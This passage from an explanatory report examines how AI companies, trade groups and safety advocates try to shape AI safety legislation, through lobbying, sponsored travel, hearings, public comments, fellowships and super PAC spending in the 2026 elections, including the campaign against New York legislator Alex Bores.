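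His current proposals go further and include internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a waiting period before companies use AI to build more powerful AI. Federal law would mainly set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter.

### Concern, predictability or capture?

Companies that support regulation usually say they are worried about the risks. Their critics often suspect regulatory capture. A third possibility is that companies mostly want one predictable set of rules. A company can have all three motives, but they lead to different expectations about which bills it will support.

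Anthropic in particular has faced accusations of regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it on X of pursuing capture through fear-mongering, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of advanced AI. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, responded to Amodei's December post by describing capture in six steps, which 华尔街见闻 reproduces. In his account, chief executives draft the laws that will govern them, and their political committees fund politicians, who pass those laws. Regulators then receive broad discretion, the industry influences how they use it, and consumers suffer. Massie thought AI had reached about the third step.

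Massie is right that Anthropic drafted legislation and that AI companies and executives fund political committees. But the richest of those committees, Leading the Future, tried to defeat the sponsor of New York's law. The later steps of regulatory capture have hardly begun, because the three state laws give regulators little discretion, with New York's new office as the main exception. Amodei's federal proposals would give regulators much more of the discretion that capture requires.

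A narrower charge is that large companies want expensive rules to keep out smaller rivals. Supporters of safety bills reply that technology firms rarely lobby for such barriers. They usually oppose regulation, and when they expect to lose, they ask for a mild law that is the same everywhere, as they did with data privacy. SB 1047 could have burdened start-ups that were raising enough money to train large models, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Altman's licensing proposal is the clearest exception, since a licence keeps out everyone who can't get one, but OpenAI did not pursue it for long.

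Amodei has also said repeatedly that regulation should exempt small companies that are not working at the frontier, as Lawfare notes, and Lehane has said much the same. Sacks still argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden small firms and independent developers more than large ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Whether he is right depends on where the threshold is set. The state laws' revenue threshold exempts nearly all start-ups, but a company just above it would have to pay for evaluators and six-monthly reports out of far less income than OpenAI or Anthropic has, so his objection becomes stronger as the proposed rules become more demanding.

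Capture can also mean keeping the rules weak, which fits OpenAI's record better. The company helped replace New York's bill with California's milder text, then backed a liability shield in Illinois. A wish for predictable rules explains the New York campaign about equally well, but not the liability shield, which no other state had adopted. Neither motive easily explains why OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits when it could have asked for a bill that copied existing state laws. It may have expected the audits to pass anyway, or thought the public would trust an audited company more. Lehane told Politico that regulation gives people confidence in AI, which is both a commercial and a civic reason to support it.

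OpenAI employees supported SB 1047 against their employer's position, even though the bill would have made the company's work harder. This is good evidence that concern about risk is genuine inside the companies. But the employees didn't change OpenAI's position, which is equally good evidence that such concern doesn't determine what a company tells legislators.

Anthropic's position is closer to what a worried company would do. It has supported rules stricter than the law required, against the wishes of its largest competitors, and Amodei says this is partly why some government departments are hostile to it. The rules cost Anthropic less than they might cost others, because it already follows many of the practices, and a reputation for safety helps it sell. The main evidence against this view is the leaked draft, which conceded more on preemption than the company had advocated in public.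 Anthropic has promised to correct that, and if the next text it gives to Congress also leaks, it will be easy to compare with the framework.

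## How do companies and advocates reach lawmakers and their staff?

A company that wants to change a safety bill can send lobbyists, work through a trade association, help pay for aides' travel, testify at hearings, answer agencies' requests for comment, or recruit members of the public to write in. Safety groups use many of the same methods. They also sponsor bills, and their donors pay for experts to work in congressional offices.

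### Direct lobbying

In direct lobbying, a company's employees or hired lobbyists talk to legislators, aides and officials about a particular decision. Sometimes the aides start the conversation. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino, for example, said congressional offices had asked what the company's framework would look like as a bill.

AI is a new subject for most lobbyists. Greta Joynes, who leads the technology practice at the large lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, said in 2025 that AI had not come up in her work two years earlier, but "now I talk about AI issues every day" (Bloomberg Government, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025). Washington lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*).

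The table shows what five companies spent on federal lobbying in two recent quarters. The 2025 figures come from Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025), except Google's, which comes from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

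| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.99 million | +3% |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million | −1% |
| Anthropic | $1.01 million | $1.97 million | +95% |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million | −34% |
| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.2 million | +30% |

Meta remained the largest spender on lobbying among the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The watchdog group POGO found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23 percent more that quarter than in the one before.

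These totals are a poor measure of lobbying on safety bills. Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, online safety, digital taxes and trade, and they don't have to report how much they spend on each subject. Anthropic's list of lobbying subjects for the second quarter of 2026 was narrower and included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Anthropic may therefore spend as much on safety bills as companies with much larger totals.

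Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* counted 324 lobbyists working for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the second quarter of 2026. That is about three for every five members of Congress.

Nvidia's case shows how hard it is to tell what lobbying money achieves. The company spent $80,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024 and $1.9 million in the same quarter of 2025, when Congress was considering limits on AI chip exports. By the end of 2025, lawmakers had dropped such limits from the annual defence bill and the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could also speak directly to Trump, who cited a call with him as one reason for not sending the National Guard to San Francisco. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much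 the lobbyists influenced these policy decisions and how much Huang did.

Heavy spending can also fail. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted a single national standard.

### What lobbyists must disclose

Quarterly federal lobbying reports show who lobbied, for whom, on what, and at what cost, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a website that republishes them. Each report lists the bills, the lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and agencies the lobbyists contacted. These disclosures allowed Axios to report that Anthropic's lobbyists had met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

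Lobbyists don't have to disclose which legislator or aide they met, what they said, or whether their client supported the bill. They also don't have to file the marked-up bill text they hand over. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying don't count as lobbyists, so a chief executive can usually call a senator without being listed in a report. Advertisements that urge the public to call Congress are generally exempt from disclosure too.

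Lobbying fees can also be counted twice, because a company's own total is meant to include what it paid outside firms, and those firms report the same fees separately. LegiList therefore counts only the larger figure for each organisation, and arrives at $5.33 billion for all federal lobbying in 2025. Adding the two kinds of report together would give more than $6.1 billion. Double counting may explain why POGO's totals are higher than those in the press. Its percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, whereas the figures in the table add up to $4.4 million.

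States have their own disclosure rules, and their filings can fill gaps in insiders' accounts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025), Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills such as the RAISE Act. That act's sponsors, however, talked mostly about pressure from venture capital firms and trade groups. They may have noticed the loudest opponents more than the quiet ones.

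### Hiring former officials

Companies often hire people whom officials already know. OpenAI chose Governor Newsom's former chief of staff to run global policy, and Andreessen Horowitz hired a long-time friend of Newsom's to lobby against SB 1047. Former members of Congress and senior aides must wait one or two years before lobbying their old colleagues, but they can advise an employer on strategy in the meantime.

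Clients pay lobbyists partly for their relationships with lawmakers. The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so the drop probably came from losing the connection. The study didn't test whether such lobbyists change more votes.

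Ties to one party can hurt a company when the other takes power. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staffers to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). Dario Amodei responded with a post about the company's cooperation with the administration. By then, Anthropic had signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and offered its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1.

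### Trade associations

A trade association can follow hundreds of bills that no single company would have time for, and it publishes much of its work. When Congress was writing the defence bill in 2025, the Business Software Alliance released a detailed analysis of the AI provisions, listing the ones it liked and disliked. An aide with little time can use this kind of analysis as a checklist.

CCIA, a trade association of internet and communications firms, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law passed in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it first did so at a committee hearing on March 4. On May 7, Kyle Sepe, who manages CCIA's state policy, asked Governor Ned Lamont in a letter to veto the bill, warning that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment." Lamont, a Democrat, signed it.

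CCIA's warning about fragmentation could apply to almost any state bill. A legislator can fix a vague definition by rewriting it, but can answer a complaint about fragmentation only by copying other states or dropping the bill. Hochul chose to copy California, so the argument can succeed with a governor who wants consistency, though Lamont evidently gave it less weight.

CCIA has also tried to put a price on fragmentation. According to Broadband Breakfast, the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. About $561 billion of this is additional tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends on several assumptions:

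1. State laws significantly slow the adoption of AI.
2. Businesses would adopt it sooner if Congress overrode those laws.
3. Earlier adoption would make businesses more productive.
4. Higher productivity would raise the profits and wages that the government taxes.

If the effect on adoption were half as large as Wagener assumes, the $600 billion would shrink to about $320 billion. With no effect, it would be about $39 billion. The assumed effect is also large. The federal government collects roughly a sixth of national output in tax, so the other $561 billion in revenue would require more than $3 trillion of extra output by 2035.

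No independent estimate supports these assumptions. They are especially doubtful for safety bills, which put duties on a few developers and none on the hospitals or banks that buy their products. Overriding such laws would probably do little to speed up adoption. Wagener's figure covers state AI laws of every kind, and the same analysis includes a count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A legislator considering preemption only for safety laws can't use the $600 billion figure to estimate the benefit.

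Preemption could still save money. A start-up that sells hiring software in 50 states might well delay a product because the states' rules conflict, and CCIA's members know more about such costs than most legislators do. But evidence from particular companies about particular laws would be more useful than a national total.

### Sponsored travel

The ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of the trade association ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, in May 2026. Over three days they took tours, went to dinners and heard briefings from executives of Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, identified many of the aides' offices. The group included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of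 Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, two of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

House rules allow an organisation that employs lobbyists to pay only for trips to one-day events. A separate nonprofit without lobbyists can pay for longer ones. This probably explains why the institute, rather than ITI, sponsored the trip.

On June 4, four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft AI bill that would have barred new state AI regulations for three years. ITI praised it. J.B. Branch of the watchdog group Public Citizen objected that it "strips states of their authority to respond to real harms."

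The timing does not show that the trip influenced the draft. The draft was 269 pages long, so its authors must have written most of it before the aides left for Austin. It also required outside safety audits of large developers twice a year, although Shaw describes ITI and its members as lobbying for voluntary safety standards. Comparing drafts from before and after the trip would give better evidence.

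Such trips are more likely to have a gradual effect. Aides who spend three days with a company's staff know whom to call with a technical question, and they may hear that company's answer first. Sponsors can reasonably argue that aides need to see how the technology works before they write rules for it. But an aide who hears only from companies in Austin will need to learn their critics' views elsewhere.

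### Hearings

Hearings give companies and their critics a chance to address legislators on the record. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses into themes, and identified three industry ideas that senators took up:

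- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies must lead, because AI built elsewhere will spread other countries' values.

The clearest example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company hoped to help with climate change and cancer one day, but that its systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification.

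Other examples are weaker. Leach notes that Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, and Senator Cory Booker both said the AI "genie" was out of the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. As Leach reports, Blumenthal doubted that a pause in AI development would happen. But he also compared the industry to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds more like an argument for regulation than against it.

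The study also doesn't measure how often senators repeated each idea or what they believed beforehand. It counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but elsewhere it lists 21 witnesses. Its witness table lists the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry, although he had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The sixth hearing focused on insiders' perspectives, and its witnesses included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

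Hearings are therefore useful to safety advocates as well. They also produce quotable promises, such as Altman's licensing proposal at the first hearing.

### Public comments

Federal agencies often ask for written comments before they issue a rule or publish a policy, and anyone may reply. Critics of the industry worry about "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in the sources that commenters cited.

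The researchers found 40 federal requests for comment that dealt closely with AI and had led to a government response. These drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed very short comments, mass mailings and attachments such as news articles, which left 2,664 comments, including 709 from businesses. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared the groups statistically, adjusting for comment length and for repeated comments by the same organisation.

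| Commenter | All citations, compared with a business | Research articles, compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 1.1 times (no clear difference) |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| University | 2.4 times | 8.2 times |

A business comment of typical length cited only about four sources, most of them websites. Trade associations cited much more legal and government material than businesses did. The researchers suggest this reflects a division of labour, in which companies describe their own views and their associations make the legal case.

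These results are only limited evidence against information capture through public comments, because citation counts don't measure quality and a company may describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything. The researchers also point out that industry has large advantages in lobbying, testimony and the media. They criticise companies for demanding "evidence-based policymaking" while supplying less evidence than others do.

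Civil society groups and universities also cite themselves. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups, while 10 were businesses. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64 percent of those articles were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

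The earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is divided on whether comments change rules. Some studies found that well-resourced businesses influence final rules more than others do. A study of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments were not accompanied by any change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to protect the rule in court. Commenting will become more important for safety laws if New York's new AI office uses its power to add reporting rules.

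### Paid grassroots campaigns

In a paid grassroots campaign, an organisation pays to find people who will contact officials, usually through an advertisement that leads to a form letter or petition. Andreessen Horowitz offered one against SB 1047, and the American Innovators Network used others against the RAISE Act. The people who sign may sincerely hold the view but might never have written without the advertisement.

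Build American AI is a national advocacy nonprofit linked to the super PAC Leading the Future. In November 2025, its backers announced a $10 million campaign for a federal AI law that would override state rules. OpenAI spent less than an eighth of that on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. If the group publishes supporters' names, legislators can learn that those people agreed to be listed, but not how strongly they feel or how many advertisements it took to find them.

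Lobbying is easier to trace in New York because lobbyists there must file their contracts with the state. This helps explain how Transformer could report on the American Innovators Network's agreements.

There is little evidence that mass messages persuade officials. Tran and colleagues excluded identical and nearly identical comments from their study because earlier research had found that such comments have little measurable influence on final rules. Legislators have to win elections, so they may respond to mass messages more than agencies do. But most of the letters that New York legislators received about the RAISE Act supported it, despite the money spent against it. Paid campaigns may be more useful for giving politicians who already oppose a bill some evidence that the public agrees with them.

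### Safety groups

Some of the money spent on influencing AI policy supports regulation, though safety advocates often present themselves as outspent. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic spends more on federal lobbying than OpenAI and has supported stricter rules than its competitors have, and POGO itself notes that some companies favour more oversight. Transformer observed in 2025 that many safety advocates are wealthy, partly because they joined the AI industry early, and that they donate to politicians who share their concerns. Still, no safety group is known to employ nearly as many lobbyists as the large companies.

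Sponsoring bills has been the groups' most effective method. SB 53 began with three sponsoring groups and became law, and few company lobbyists have had a similar success. Critics can object that private groups with their own donors and beliefs should not write the first draft of a law. The sponsors can reply that California publishes their names, that legislators then amend the draft in public, and that companies write drafts too. Anthropic's federal bill, for example, circulated in Congress for some time before the public knew about it.

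Private briefings are harder to check. Astral Codex Ten's account of a conversation about AI risk in Wiener's office is one of the few descriptions of such a meeting, and it comes from the advocates' side. It suggests that a single conversation can matter a lot when a legislator has not yet formed an opinion. But Wiener was also going to San Francisco's AI salons, so he might have taken up the subject anyway.

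The most disputed method is paying for experts to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, funds fellows who spend a year or more in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. Its largest early funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also supports research on catastrophic AI risks. Politico reported in October 2023 that critics saw the fellows as a way to steer Congress towards those risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some critics added that licensing rules would help leading developers, including Anthropic, a company to which people at the foundation had personal ties. Horizon denied that it or its donors direct the fellows' work.

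As critics argue, a donor can influence Congress by choosing which kind of expert to pay for, even without instructing the expert. The same objection applies to industry. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. The society said the companies had no say in choosing the fellows.

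It is hard to measure what fellows change, because an office that asks for an AI expert is probably interested in AI already and would likely work on more AI bills than other offices even without one. Congressional offices have few technical staff, and without fellows some would rely more on lobbyists for explanations. A reasonable safeguard would be for each office to publish which bills its fellows work on and who pays them, whether that is a safety donor or a technology company.

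## What does election money do to lawmakers who write safety bills?

Unlike lobbyists, who can only ask a legislator to change a bill, super PACs can make the legislator's next election harder. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, puts AI super PACs' spending on the 2026 elections at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Two venture capitalists and OpenAI's president gave most of the money for the side that wants light regulation. Anthropic's chief executive and other people who work in AI gave to the side that wants more regulation. The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Bores lost a congressional primary in June, but the winner had co-sponsored the same law.

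### The model from cryptocurrency

The industry's largest group, Leading the Future, copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept, describes the main elements. The method works roughly like this:

1. Raise far more money than a typical candidate can.
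2. Announce the total early, before legislators have committed themselves on the industry's bills.
3. Spend heavily against a few opponents, with advertisements about whatever will hurt them most.
4. Give smaller sums to friendly candidates in both parties.
5. Leave other legislators to draw their own conclusions.

The method is cheap because attacking a few lawmakers can threaten the rest. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and spent about $8 million against Bores. At that price, it could have paid for about a dozen such attacks. Most of the 535 voting members of Congress were therefore never going to be targets, but no member could be sure of being spared.

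Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost his seat in 2024. White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the network said at the time, "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Fairshake and Armstrong didn't have to prove that the money had decided the race, because it was enough that other politicians thought it might have.

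Some of the same people worked on both campaigns. Josh Vlasto, a longtime adviser to Fairshake, runs Leading the Future. White also names OpenAI's Chris Lehane, a Coinbase board member, among the people who helped establish Fairshake. This supports the claim that Lehane helped design the model, but isn't evidence that he directs Leading the Future. OpenAI denies any role in the super PAC, and the documented link between the two is a donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

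### Who pays for the groups

Four people gave more than 99 percent of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future's main committee had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

The group's own figures are much higher. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. Part of the difference is probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Another part may belong to the network's advocacy nonprofit, Build American AI, whose income doesn't appear in election filings. A legislator deciding how worried to be would have heard the larger number.

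Meta runs its own political committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker of the industry's spending, lists one for state races in Texas, another for Illinois, and two that were dormant in June, one of which had $45 million.

Public First is the main network on the other side. Sledge reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given at least $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. The gift can still help the group's campaigns, because having money for its other work makes it easier to raise what it needs for elections. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group, relies on technology workers. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by October, and that researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation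 Redwood were among the individual donors to the wider cause.

| Group | Main donors | Raised | Known spending | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, with Think Big (for Democrats) and American Mission (for Republicans) | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $75.8 million by July | $24.7 million by July; about $10 million on the general election | Light regulation under one national law |
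| Build American AI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | $10 million campaign announced in 2025 | A federal law that overrides state rules |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $45 million in the largest | None from the largest by June | Less state regulation |
| Public First, with Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans) | Amodei; Anthropic, through the nonprofit | At least $21 million, including the nonprofit | About $15 million on Bores alone | Stronger safeguards |
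| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers | $11.7 million by October | $612,000 in one North Carolina race | Stronger regulation |

The safety side is now a substantial force, with $48 million in spending by groups and individual donors, according to Curi. Totals for "AI money" therefore combine opposing campaigns. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), for example, Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and describes the spending as an effort to drown out ordinary voters. That total includes Anthropic's donations, although Anthropic's allies were spending against Leading the Future.

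Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's findings. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### The campaign against Bores

Bores was running for New York's 12th District, a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan that Jerrold Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future named him its first target in November 2025. Governor Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the RAISE Act, so attacking its sponsor could warn her and legislators elsewhere who were considering similar bills.

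Bores may also have looked easy to beat. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when the group chose him. If the group wanted to show that regulating AI ends careers, he was a convenient target because he would probably have lost anyway.

The advertisements were about immigration enforcement, not AI. They attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency deeply unpopular among Manhattan Democrats. Bores had quit Palantir over its ICE contracts, according to Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities of Big Tech* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir.

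Most New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, so an advertisement criticising Bores for it might have helped him. The group therefore talked to voters about ICE instead. Politicians knew from the group's own announcements why it was attacking Bores, so they took the campaign as a warning about AI bills. Bores said the purpose was to frighten other legislators. He had an interest in saying so, but his reading is hard to dispute given the group's public statements about its target and its reasons.

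Public First and other safety donors defended Bores. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other outside groups also spent money on the race, and Sataua puts the total at more than $40 million, the most for any House primary in this election cycle.

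Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, who came second of five candidates. The winner, Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, also campaigned on AI safety. A news report on Encode's website describes Lasher as a fellow critic of the technology industry and a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, which Bores also supported.

The two sides disagreed about what the result meant. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios that a backlash against the advertising had taken Bores to "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). He also thought Leading the Future's failure to celebrate showed that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. Piper had similarly argued a few days earlier that the crypto model does not work for AI (*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, 2026).

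The backlash was probably real, since Bores gained attention and support soon after the group named him. But $15 million of friendly advertising could also lift an obscure candidate in the polls, and with only one race to study, nobody can separate the two effects. Leading the Future's silence is also weak evidence, because a group that has just helped beat a popular regulator in a Democratic primary may have good reasons not to boast about it.

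Bores later told The Intercept that all this money had made AI a more prominent issue. His experience could both encourage and deter legislators thinking of writing similar bills. He became nationally known and attracted powerful allies, but he lost, so he will not be in Congress to write the federal version.

### Wiener and other races

Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's main safety bills and was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco, was at least as obvious a target as Bores. But a July tally by Citation Needed, White's newsletter, shows that Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing Democrats, almost all of it against Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans. So the network spent little or nothing against Wiener before California's June primary. He then faced Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat, in the general election.

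Leading the Future has not explained this choice. Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for years and was much better known than Bores, so an attack on him would have been more likely to fail. This suggests a limit of the Fairshake model, since a group that depends on its reputation for ending careers has to avoid strong opponents, including some of the legislators it would most like to stop.

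In the Illinois primaries, the network spent $1.43 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.14 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won, according to figures collected by Guardrails Alliance (2026).

In North Carolina's 1st District, the money itself became a campaign issue. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout win her primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) includes an advertisement that attacked Buckhout over her support from an AI super PAC. She lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

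The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race in November. American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent.

Public First spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th District. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat whom another super PAC focused on AI regulation had backed in the primary, won the seat.

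### Why the industry's money went quiet

Most voters knew little about cryptocurrency in 2024, so a candidate could accept the industry's help without losing much support. AI, however, was no longer obscure in 2026. Voters were worried about jobs and electricity prices, and they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, Stan reports. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about the industry. It had found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024.

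Leading the Future changed its approach after the Bores race. A person familiar with its strategy said in June that the network was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale, according to the report on Encode's website. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although it had $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

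Many congressional districts are so safe for one party that the primary decides who will represent them, so a group that wants influence in both parties would spend early anyway. That may explain part of the shift, but it doesn't explain why Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent in a year when control of Congress was at stake, which fits Claypool's explanation better.

OpenAI had tried to distance itself from Leading the Future. On June 1, three weeks before the New York primary, it stated that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views". OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) also said that the company had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that employees were free to donate in their own names, and that OpenAI did not direct the group or have any insight into its operations.

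The claim about donations is credible, because super PACs must name their donors and the filings list the Brockmans as individuals. The company did not say whether it had given money to advocacy nonprofits. Even if it gave nothing, legislators could hardly ignore that OpenAI's president was one of the group's largest funders, and a personal donation has the same effect on a nervous legislator as a corporate one.

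OpenAI's staff seem to have seen the problem similarly. Greg and Anna Brockman had promised an AI super PAC a total of $50 million (Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). At the end of September, Brockman told employees that he had no plans to give the second half, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to trace the decision to pressure from staff. Employees who supported SB 1047 in 2024 had failed to change the company's position, but two years later they cost the super PAC, a successor to the bill's opponents, $25 million. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

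### What the groups say in their own defence

Leading the Future says it wants a national law rather than no law. After the Bores race, Vlasto said the group would keep backing candidates who support a federal framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The group also told Curi that an AI bill will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. By then, it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

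The point about 60 votes is correct, and support for both parties is consistent with it. The campaign against Bores is harder to reconcile with this defence. He had negotiated with AI companies over his bill and accepted large cuts to get it signed, and a coalition for "smart guardrails" would need legislators like him.

Safety donors say they are responding to a threat the industry created. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating because of Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want politicians to feel that they "can't say anything" for fear of a rich and ruthless opponent. His account suggests that announcing a huge fund can motivate people to donate to the other side. Fairshake faced no comparable opposition in 2024.

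Critics can reply that the safety groups use the same tools. Public First also splits its money between two committees, one for each party, and Guardrails Alliance runs negative campaigns, including against some Democrats. Other Democrats warn that these campaigns could elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. A legislator who doubts a safety bill on technical grounds might now worry about attacks from safety groups too.

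### Counting wins in November 2026

Super PACs like to advertise their win rates. Fairshake's spokesman claimed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the other 18. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. Its largest loss was in Ohio, where Brown won a Senate seat despite the $64 million the industry spent to defeat him.

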